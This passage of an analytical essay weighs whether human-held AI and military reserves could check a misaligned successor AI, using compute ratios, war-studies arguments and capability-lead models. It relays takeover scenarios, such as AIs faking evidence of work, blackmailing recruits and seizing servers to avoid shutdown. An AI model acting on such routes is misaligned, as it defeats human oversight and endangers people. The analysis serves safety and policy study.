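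Copying and shared learning would matter most in a contest with reserves. A submarine officer needs years of training, and the navy loses that experience if the officer dies. The successor AI could restore a lost copy from a backup and make thousands of copies of its best specialist in any subject. If one copy learned how a navy hides its submarines, the others could soon know it too. Genewein and colleagues note, however, that a record of what another agent saw and did can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. A leader who can talk directly with every member of an organization also needs fewer layers of management, so a million copies might waste less effort on coordination than a million people.

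It is unclear whether a million identical copies of an AI would be worth a million people. Human groups do well partly because their members know different things, and Genewein and colleagues don't know how much of this benefit a group of near-identical AIs could get. Identical copies would probably also share blind spots, so a deception that fooled one would be likely to fool them all, a common-mode failure on the AI's side.

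The paper also makes this view harder to separate from the one that relies on superior intelligence. If millions or billions of human-level copies each ran orders of magnitude faster than a person, it would be hard to deny that together they were a superintelligence. A state that capped the intelligence of each copy but let the number grow might still face the superintelligence it had tried to prevent.

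### Reserves as a share of the total

If numbers and resources decide the outcome, the argument that the reserves are futile no longer depends on a large capability gap, but it also can't rely on the claim that superior plans overcome any quantity of reserves. How much the reserves matter then depends on their share of the world's computing power, energy and machinery, and a larger share always helps.

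Computing power is the easiest of these to quantify. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. If the successor AI controlled 80% of that and the reserves held the other 20%, the reserves would have the equivalent of 3.2 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at the time, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates at about 2.9 million.

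If both sides run equally good copies, the successor has four for each one in reserve. At the roughly 15 digital workers per chip implied by the estimate for OpenAI, that is 192 million against 48 million. Those totals are very uncertain, but the ratio doesn't depend on them. If each of the successor's copies is ten times as productive, its advantage in total output rises to 40 to 1. The same calculation for other shares gives:

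| Successor's share of computing power | Equal copies | Successor's copies ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 190 to 1 |

These are ratios of cognitive work, and the odds in a fight need not follow them.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold difference would appear in a little over two years, because the treaty would keep the reserve models from improving in the same way.

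The reserves' share would shrink too. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued and the successor got all the new chips, reserves that began with 20% would have less than 7% after one year and about 2% after two, even if they stayed intact. After two years, the successor would be ahead by 44 to 1 with equal copies and by 440 to 1 with the tenfold advantage. Old chips may also be less useful than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. To keep a constant share, states would have to expand their reserves every year as fast as the whole industry grew.

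The calculation also assumes that the AIs on the reserve computers are loyal. Karnofsky thinks humanity's position would be especially bad if the AIs people relied on for help had joined the other side. If half the reserve copies in the 80/20 example did so, the successor's advantage would rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1. Idle computers are also a danger. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with a lot of computing power and few AIs, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could multiply on them. A secret data center that a state keeps switched off for an emergency fits that description.

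The AI can also lose its advantage in numbers, because people can destroy chips. If the states in the 80/20 example wrecked nine tenths of the successor's computing power and kept their own, it would have 8 units left against their 20. If both sides' copies were equally productive, the states would be ahead by 2.5 to 1, but if the successor's copies were ten times as productive, it would still be ahead by 4 to 1. Cutting the power would also reduce its numbers until the power came back. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An AI that held every chip on Earth would still hold only a small part of the world's energy supply unless the states had given it the power stations too. A state with no AI chips in reserve could therefore have something valuable if its own crews ran the power stations that the successor's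 data centers relied on.

### Copies on servers are not soldiers or factories

The main objection to counting copies is that three hundred million copies on servers can't carry rifles or repair turbines, and people can switch the servers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and that if their plans became obvious, people could attack the few places where most of the servers are and greatly reduce the number of AIs.

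Karnofsky replies that the AIs would first get hold of property where nobody could shut them down. They could recruit people to rent buildings and servers, using deception, blackmail, or honest promises to treat them well later. Quantitative trading could pay for this. They could also stay on a company's own servers and fake the evidence that they were doing their jobs. From a secure base they could design weapons, operate robots remotely, and have factories build more robots with hidden controls. Attacking the base might eventually become so dangerous that governments would hesitate, as they do with many small countries today. He compares the situation to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, which he thinks ought to worry anyone.

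Amodei's answer is similar. His geniuses could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

These replies are convincing about how an AI could gain influence in peacetime, but less so about a conflict that has already begun, because hired people can quit or inform on their employer, and governments can freeze bank accounts and seize buildings. Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown speculative and offers its steps as examples. A successor AI would depend on those steps less than the AIs he imagines would, since it would need to recruit and trade mainly to get what the states had held back.

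An AI that still needed people to run the power stations could not kill them without losing its electricity. In a comment on the copy of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader guesses that the AI would need at least many thousands of humanlike robots to run the stations, drive the fuel trucks and build more robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replies that the AI could use existing chips and salvaged parts for decades while it built up the rest. How soon it could manage without people depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply. Until then, the people who keep its power on have leverage over it, however many copies it can run.

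## The view that war, institutions and physics limit any mind

Better plans and millions of copies both amount to more thinking. Some political scientists and computer scientists doubt that more thinking would give an AI as much power as the case against reserves requires. They don't deny that AI may become extremely capable, but they argue that opponents in a war adapt, large organizations change slowly, and there are facts no mind can discover. If these limits are strict enough, reserves could be useful even against a vastly more capable AI.

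The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can, to help the country that builds it in war, but he thinks people easily overstate how much. James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to a superintelligence. He similarly argues that none of it would let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, which could still retaliate. Both write about states that use AI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs with their own agency, so parts of the case need changing before they apply to a misaligned successor AI.

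### Fearon's demand for limits

Fearon illustrates his complaint with an imaginary exchange. If an AI could seize a country's nuclear command system electronically, he replies, the country should cut that system off from every network. If the AI instead brainwashes or blackmails the people who run the system, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. If it invents a perfect missile defense, its enemies could smuggle in small bombs. If it can also detect all smuggling, he answers, "That would really be something." He calls this Calvinball, after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

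If people may assume that an AI has every ability physics allows, they can always think of another threat, and no defense will meet them all. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build the AI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

An unwelcome conclusion doesn't make a premise false, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this one. The draft treaty on their book's website is meant to stop anyone from building such an AI. Fearon's demand is still a fair one to make of an argument, and it is useful to states with reserves. They can't list every plan the AI might have, so a limit that holds for any plan would help them more than a defense against one particular attack. The laws of physics supply the most certain limits, but some of these,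 such as the impossibility of faster-than-light travel, have little military use. Fearon's other limits are more relevant to the contest.

### Randomness

Suppose a general chooses where to attack by flipping a coin in a private room. Fearon argues that no AI could anticipate the choice before the order goes out. A coin obeys the laws of mechanics, so an AI with enough detail about the flip could in principle predict the result, but the AI doesn't have that detail.

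Weisiger makes the same point using game theory. Opponents in war learn to use mixed strategies, choosing among several moves at random with fixed probabilities, because predictable armies lose. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of contests.

If the states randomize their defense, the AI can't gain by predicting it, but it keeps its advantage in the fight that follows. Suppose the AI can attack along either of two routes and the states can defend only one. They win 80% of the time if they guess the route correctly and 20% if they don't. If they choose by flipping a coin, they win 50% of the time whichever route the AI takes, however intelligent it is. But if the AI has much better weapons, so that the states win 10% of the time when they guess right and 2% when they guess wrong, flipping a coin gives them only a 6% chance.

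The limits on what intelligence can do protect hidden reserves more than they protect armies. If a state moves a reserve at random among 20 sites and the AI can strike four of them, the AI has a 20% chance of hitting it, however clever it is. To be sure of hitting it, the AI would need enough weapons to strike all 20 sites, or would have to see the reserve move. Seeing it move might be easy, because a state whose cameras, telephones and fuel deliveries run on the successor AI can hide little from it. In a footnote, Fearon raises the possibility that an AI has secretly turned all of a country's generals, and he says that this would imply problems far beyond the armed forces. That possibility deserves fuller discussion if a successor AI has had years of access to those generals.

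Weisiger gives the example of the German conquest of France in 1940, in which Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British commanders had understood sooner and moved forces toward the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AI might identify the best gamble available but would still risk losing it.

Chance protects the states much better against a sudden disarming strike than against a slow campaign in which the AI can survive occasional losses. A side that wins three battles out of four will usually win a long war. But an AI that has to disable every dangerous reserve at the same time can't accept a one-in-four chance of failure, since one surviving reserve might do it terrible damage.

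Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots, especially when it is new, because current AI combines impressive problem-solving with basic failures of reasoning. Determined opponents could look for these weaknesses, but they would be less likely to find any if the AI spent years in peaceful service, correcting its mistakes with its owners' help, before it turned on anyone.

### Prediction and missing information

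Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether a war will break out in a given year, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead. Both depend on interactions that nobody can observe, and the number of these interactions grows exponentially the further ahead one looks. Probabilities are also hard to estimate, because nobody can rehearse a war at full scale. A forecast therefore has to come from models full of simplifying assumptions, and it will be difficult to tell whether an AI's forecast is better than a human one or badly misleading.

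In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which Fearon cites in support, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND look for firmer limits in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Complexity could matter in a war when a military combines data from different sensors. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, a computer must work out which detections belong together, and there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10³⁶, ways to match them. If the defender adds 20 decoys, the number rises to about 7 × 10⁹⁵. Computers can use shortcuts to avoid checking every possibility, but for three or more sensors no known method finds the best match quickly in every case. According to Fearon, Geist argued in a 2023 book that combining sensor data for a disarming nuclear strike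 may be intractable even for quantum computers.

These limits apply to perfect answers, or to methods that must work in the worst case, but a commander only needs a good enough answer to the case at hand. Nobody can compute perfect play in chess, yet computers beat every human player. In June 1944, neither side could forecast the weather over the English Channel weeks ahead, but Allied forecasters spotted a short break in the storms that their German counterparts missed, and the Allies landed in Normandy. An AI that only has to predict better than its opponents can do that while staying well within Fearon's limits.

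However, an AI that predicts better than its opponents might still not act. Even the best forecaster in the world might not know whether its plan has a 98% or a 60% chance of success, since it can't test the plan either. This uncertainty protects the reserves only if the AI is cautious.

Missing information is harder to overcome than difficult computation, because more chips help with computation but can't recover a fact that no sensor or document recorded. An AI may be able to infer the fact from other evidence. For example, deliveries of concrete and diesel could reveal a bunker, so states would have to hide the deliveries too.

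### Prepared defenses

Modern firepower makes it dangerous to gather an army in one place. According to Weisiger, defenders therefore spread out, hide, combine different kinds of forces, and give up ground to gain time, which makes breakthroughs exceptionally difficult. An AI could find the best way through such a defense, but the attacker would still take heavy losses. Fearon also guesses that AGI would favor defenders once more than one country had it, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to better sensors and more accurate fire.

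New weapons provoke new defenses. As drones became important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and netting. Any technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so Weisiger expects an army built around AGI to need constant replacements, perhaps faster than its factories could make them. He finds superhuman performance most plausible in cyberwar, but points out that Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society despite having every reason to use all its cyber weapons. He thinks an AI would have no reliable way into a computer that is physically disconnected from every network.

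Weisiger has in mind an advanced military that has prepared for its enemy. He accepts that the gap between such militaries and unprepared ones would widen, and cites the 2003 Iraq War as an example of what happens to the unprepared. Armed forces that had handed their logistics, sensors and communications to the successor AI might count as unprepared however good their equipment was, because the enemy would already control the supplies their defenses depend on.

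The speed of adaptation also matters. Russia and Ukraine answer each other's inventions at roughly the same pace. If the AI could change its methods in days while the states needed months, their countermeasures would usually be out of date. Simple ones, such as putting up netting, using decoys or cutting a cable, might still work, since they don't require anyone to understand the latest attack.

Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions that use advanced AI to become even harder to attack. This would help a state protect a bunker, but it would also help the AI protect its data centers from a state whose reserves are supposed to destroy them.

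Fearon says cyberattacks could also make commanders stop trusting their own equipment, because when something fails, they can't tell whether the enemy broke it. If both sides have this problem, he thinks they might be slightly less willing to start a war. But if one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's communications and sensors, he says its conventional attacks could become much stronger, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. States that have stopped developing AI would be in a poor position to prevent such an advantage.

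### Political control

Winning battles doesn't by itself give the winner political control. The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger observes that a lack of military power was not the reason. He doesn't think cleverer propaganda would have made the difference, because no message, however well worded, would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. People who suspected that an AI had written a message might resist harder. Fearon likewise calls it fanciful that an AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of anything, and he expects AI propaganda to produce more skepticism and division.

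Weisiger's argument is about conquerors who want living subjects to obey them, which a misaligned AI might not want. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 never has to govern a hostile population, because it kills nearly everyone. The argument is therefore strongest while the AI still depends on human workers, who could refuse to work for it.

Division might also help the AI. Before anyone uses the reserves, enough of the right people have to agree that the AI has turned against them. If the public and its leaders no longer believe any evidence, including genuine evidence of treachery, the AI doesn't need to convince them of anything in particular to prevent that agreement.

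### Organizations and the pace of change

According to Fearon, even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories and settle many small questions about production. The armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms. The people making these decisions want different things and keep information to themselves.

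Fearon connects this problem to two theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of mild conditions. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved, roughly, that any voting rule with at least three possible outcomes will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting what they want. These results also apply to any rule an AI could design.

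Both theorems allow one exception, a single individual who decides everything. Copies of one AI that share the same goals have no conflicting preferences to combine, so they can act as that individual. States with separate reserves cannot, and they would have to agree, despite distrusting one another, on whether the AI was hostile and whose reserves to risk first. Fearon's limit might therefore constrain the states more than the AI. It would slow the AI mainly while the AI depended on human contractors and crews.

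In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them, and each stage has its own speed limit. According to a summary of the paper, they also hold that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence, and that "superintelligence" is incoherent once one separates capability from power. A Roman engineer was presumably about as intelligent as a modern one, but the modern engineer can do far more because she has cranes, steel and computers.

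The distinction is a good one, but it is less reassuring for the states than it first appears, because the chips, factories and military role they would have given the successor AI are tools. Slow adoption would delay the point at which the AI ran nearly everything, but the states intend to reach that point, and a patient AI could wait. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this does not make AI a normal technology.

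Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the handover itself. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They favor policies that make society resilient over policies that keep AI in few hands, which they think create dangerous single points of failure. One successor AI with a ban on rivals is an extreme case of such concentration. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025) recommends keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, because alignment remains unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is a stronger reason to deny the successor AI so much authority than to expect reserves to work after the handover.

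In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They don't treat every bottleneck as permanent. If AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years, they ask whether the trials could be made faster. A successor AI would presumably also look for ways to speed up whatever was slowing it down.

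Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers by leading AI agents. A campaign against hidden reserves is open-ended, so the AI's lead there might be smaller than its lead in mathematics. But some of the skills a campaign needs are easy to check, which is a problem for the states. An intruder either gets into a computer or doesn't, so the AI could be superb at hacking even if it were mediocre at strategy. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve, and the result could change well before anyone builds a successor AI.

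### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

AI helped the United States and Israel strike quickly in the war they began against Iran on February 28, 2026, but almost nine months later they had no conclusive victory. Their forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, and 13,000 within a month. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted. In the war's ninth month, the dead leader's son was in charge and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

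On the first day of the attack, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases listed the site as a military facility, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven then recommended the site as a first-day target. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the attack left less time to confirm what was there.

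Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag out-of-date records. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the targeting platform contained alerts.

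An AI hunting for reserves would have the same problem with old records, because processing them faster doesn't make them accurate. But Minab is better evidence about a hurried organization than about the limits of intelligence. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An AI in charge of all the databases could have found the analyst's note and compared every site with recent images before the attack began. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope automatic checks like these will reduce errors. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has reportedly caught some anomalies.

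Deliberate concealment is harder to overcome. A Ukrainian source told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a successor AI could detect. But while nobody in Minab was trying to hide the school, a state with a reserve to protect can keep it off maps and out of databases, and can plant false records for the AI to find.

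## The view that the size and length of the lead decide

On this view, a wide enough lead would defeat any reserves, but a narrow one might not. The outcome depends on how far the successor AI is ahead of its opponents' AI, and for how long. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, since researchers can measure how far apart today's models are. The answer also depends partly on the states, which decide how far behind to let their reserves fall.

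### No single step need be decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that an AI's advantage may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals only slightly behind, such as those at level 29. People who want their country to win the race seem to assume instead that, at some level, an AI dominates everyone who has a weaker one, even one just a level below.

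The value of reserves depends on whether the successor AI can dominate by reaching a certain level or needs a lead of a certain size. Suppose it has just reached level 30. If that level is enough to dominate, reserves at level 29 are as useless as reserves at level 5. If it needs a lead of ten levels, reserves at level 21 or above prevent it from dominating, but they have to keep improving as it does.

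Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the distance view as plausible but unproven. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe as possible support, whose history of earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that states are unlikely to turn AI into military dominance quickly. On that account, a state's strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, it has.

Some abilities could still have thresholds. Going from tracking nine in ten missile submarines to tracking all of them might matter more than all the progress before it. A small lead could be decisive if it included a step like that and the other side had no time to find a countermeasure.

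The paper also gives reasons why a large lead is hard to get. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to work harder than those catching up. Followers can train their own models on the leader's answers, which engineers call distillation, or steal the model itself. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3. (Rivals might also sabotage the leader.)

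Most of these reasons assume that the followers are trying to keep up, but states that have agreed to stop are not trying to. Copying is also a poor way to build a reserve against a misaligned AI, because a stolen copy of the successor would have the successor's goals, and a model trained on its answers might pick up some of them.

One objection to the paper is that an intelligence explosion could open a huge gap before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the decisive advantage. That is a good reply to a government that hopes to win a race, but it doesn't help the holders of reserves, who worry that the AI itself would have the advantage.

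### How long a lead has to be

Paul Christiano doubts for economic reasons that a lead in AI would be decisive without very rapid change. He estimated that a small project would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, he added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought that others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's. The most realistic route he could see to a decisive lead was a sudden change in the kinds of resources that matter. If AI research went from a small part of the world's activity to nearly all of what counts, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought the same change would matter little if it came slowly, presumably because others could buy their way in.

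Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and drew a different conclusion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30% or more. His argument went like this:

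1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a secretive project could keep one. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

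Kokotajlo later decided that the last step was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

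Kokotajlo compared the AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind pushing both cars, the time gap shrinks greatly. The wind represents progress from public ideas, which matters most when most new ideas are public. He concluded that a strong automatic force works against a decisive advantage as long as many projects share in the progress.

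His correction weakens the case for a decisive lead in a race, but it matters much less if the states have stopped racing. The successor AI then makes all new progress in AI, and if the states can't use what it discovers, its lead grows whether measured in ideas or in time. Even after the correction, Kokotajlo thought that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Under a strict ban on rivals, the successor would have nearly all of that research.

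The review also quotes Christiano agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that the time needed to do so would shrink as progress speeds up. He had doubted that small entities such as companies could do this. A successor AI that runs several countries' economies has resources closer to those of a major power than to those of a company.

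Kokotajlo still defends the claim that faster progress shortens the lead an attacker needs, but the claim is weaker evidence about reserves than it seems. Most of his examples are of ships and aircraft fighting older ones, where the older side has to win the battle to survive. The United States still relies on Minuteman III missiles, which it first deployed in 1970, and an opponent with technology from decades later would have reason to fear them. When a commenter suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo replied that this might be right and that his own model was "a bit janky".

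### Lag, attack and defense

A lead is useful to an attacker only if it lasts long enough to finish the attack. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make this precise in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Their simplest model has two AIs that go through the same development, one starting later than the other. The first can attack after an attack time *A*. The second lags by *L* and then needs a defense time *D* to protect itself. The first AI ends up alone if

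*A* < *L* + *D*.

Both AIs take the same time to develop, so that time cancels out. A defender that prepares exactly as fast as its attacker still loses, because it also has to make up the lag.

The result depends on how long one assumes the lag, an attack and a defense last. In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defenses that take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defense takes 3, and the chance is about 0.3%.

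Suppose the successor AI would need 18 months to prepare an attack that disabled every reserve, and the states would need 6 months to secure their defenses once they had an equally good AI. If the states were 4 months behind, they would be ready after 10 months, well before the attack, but if they were 36 months behind, they would need 42 months and the attack would come first. With these numbers, the states can be up to 12 months behind and still be ready in time. If they never resume AI development, they will never have an equally good AI, and in this model any attack that the successor AI can eventually prepare will succeed.

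In the model, a defense is either complete or absent, and neither side starts with one. States that keep reserves would have some defense from the first day. The lag wouldn't matter if that defense held against everything the AI could later devise, but if it held only against attacks the states knew about at the handover, the lag would matter again as soon as the AI found a new attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also expect cyberattackers to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If each side can find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker can use the one it found. Defenders may do better when they have the resources to find and fix nearly all of them. Attackers are likely to have the advantage against reserves guarded by old models and a small staff.

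The paper argues that a world with several superintelligences would be better, though they might fight wars. If each new AI had a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side, and people could form coalitions with them. A joint successor would end the rivalry but remove that protection.

### How far apart the best models are now

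Nobody today has a lead like that of level 30 over level 15. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests of AI into a single number, with GPT-5 set at 150. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that the model had scored 174, five points above the previous best. About a week after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it.

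The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are a few months behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by four months and 8 points on average since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), described the gap in June as widening slightly. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

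Chinese models are similarly close on the general index. In Epoch AI's data from the start of September, the highest-scoring Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026 and scored 157.3. An American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had passed that score in March, about four months earlier.

These figures compare models that outsiders can test, but leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased ones. OpenAI's published data, for example, include an internal model. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) discusses a graph of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A state that relied on downloadable models for its reserves would therefore be further behind the best AI in existence than the public index shows.

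Short leads among competitors don't show that leads will stay short after the competition ends. Companies stay close partly because each is spending heavily to overtake the others, and models that anyone can download stay close behind the most capable ones because somebody keeps releasing new ones.

### Whether leads will widen

The clearest sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since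 then, seven times as fast.

The faster line covers less than a year and may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, the company solved those problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and drew on computing power it had not yet used. If so, OpenAI was catching up with an older trend, and the speed-up need not last. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

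Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The loss data also show a break in the trend that broader capability indices do not. METR has since suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

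Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Extending that trend gives a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that interval. One or two more scores this far above the trend would be much better evidence of acceleration.

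Evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's report of an interview. Both could be true if AI's help had become large only recently, or if it were making up for gains that were becoming harder to find.

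Progress can speed up without leads getting wider. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up about twofold. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took the lead, and Anthropic sped up in late 2025 and caught up. Their record so far fits a lead that passes from one company to another. Leads would widen if a better AI sped up its own developer's research more than its rivals', since the best unreleased model would then help to build the next one.

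For states that have frozen their reserves, it matters much less whether the leader is accelerating, because the gap grows either way.

### Reserves that stand still

At 14 points a year, a model frozen for three years is 42 points behind. Forty-two points below today's best is 132, close to the score of Google's September 2024 release of Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.7). That model is only a little over two years old, but it was already a few points behind the best model of its time, and the newest models are above the trend line. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, a frozen model would be 42 points behind after 18 months.

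A state in this position would be using a Gemini 1.5 Pro to check, or fight, something like Fable 5.2. The fictional OpenBrain had the same problem when two of its monitors were too far behind to interpret what they monitored. Running more copies of the old model wouldn't help the state much with a task that none of the copies can do.

The 42-point gap on the Epoch index is weak evidence about who would win a conflict, though, because the index is based on tests that each model takes separately. The Elo ratings that Kokotajlo borrows from chess are based on games between opponents, so a lead in Elo can be converted into a chance of winning. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about 90% of the time, and a lead of 42 means winning about 56%. A lead on the Epoch index can't be converted this way, and 42 points may not represent the same difference in ability at the top of the scale as lower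 down.

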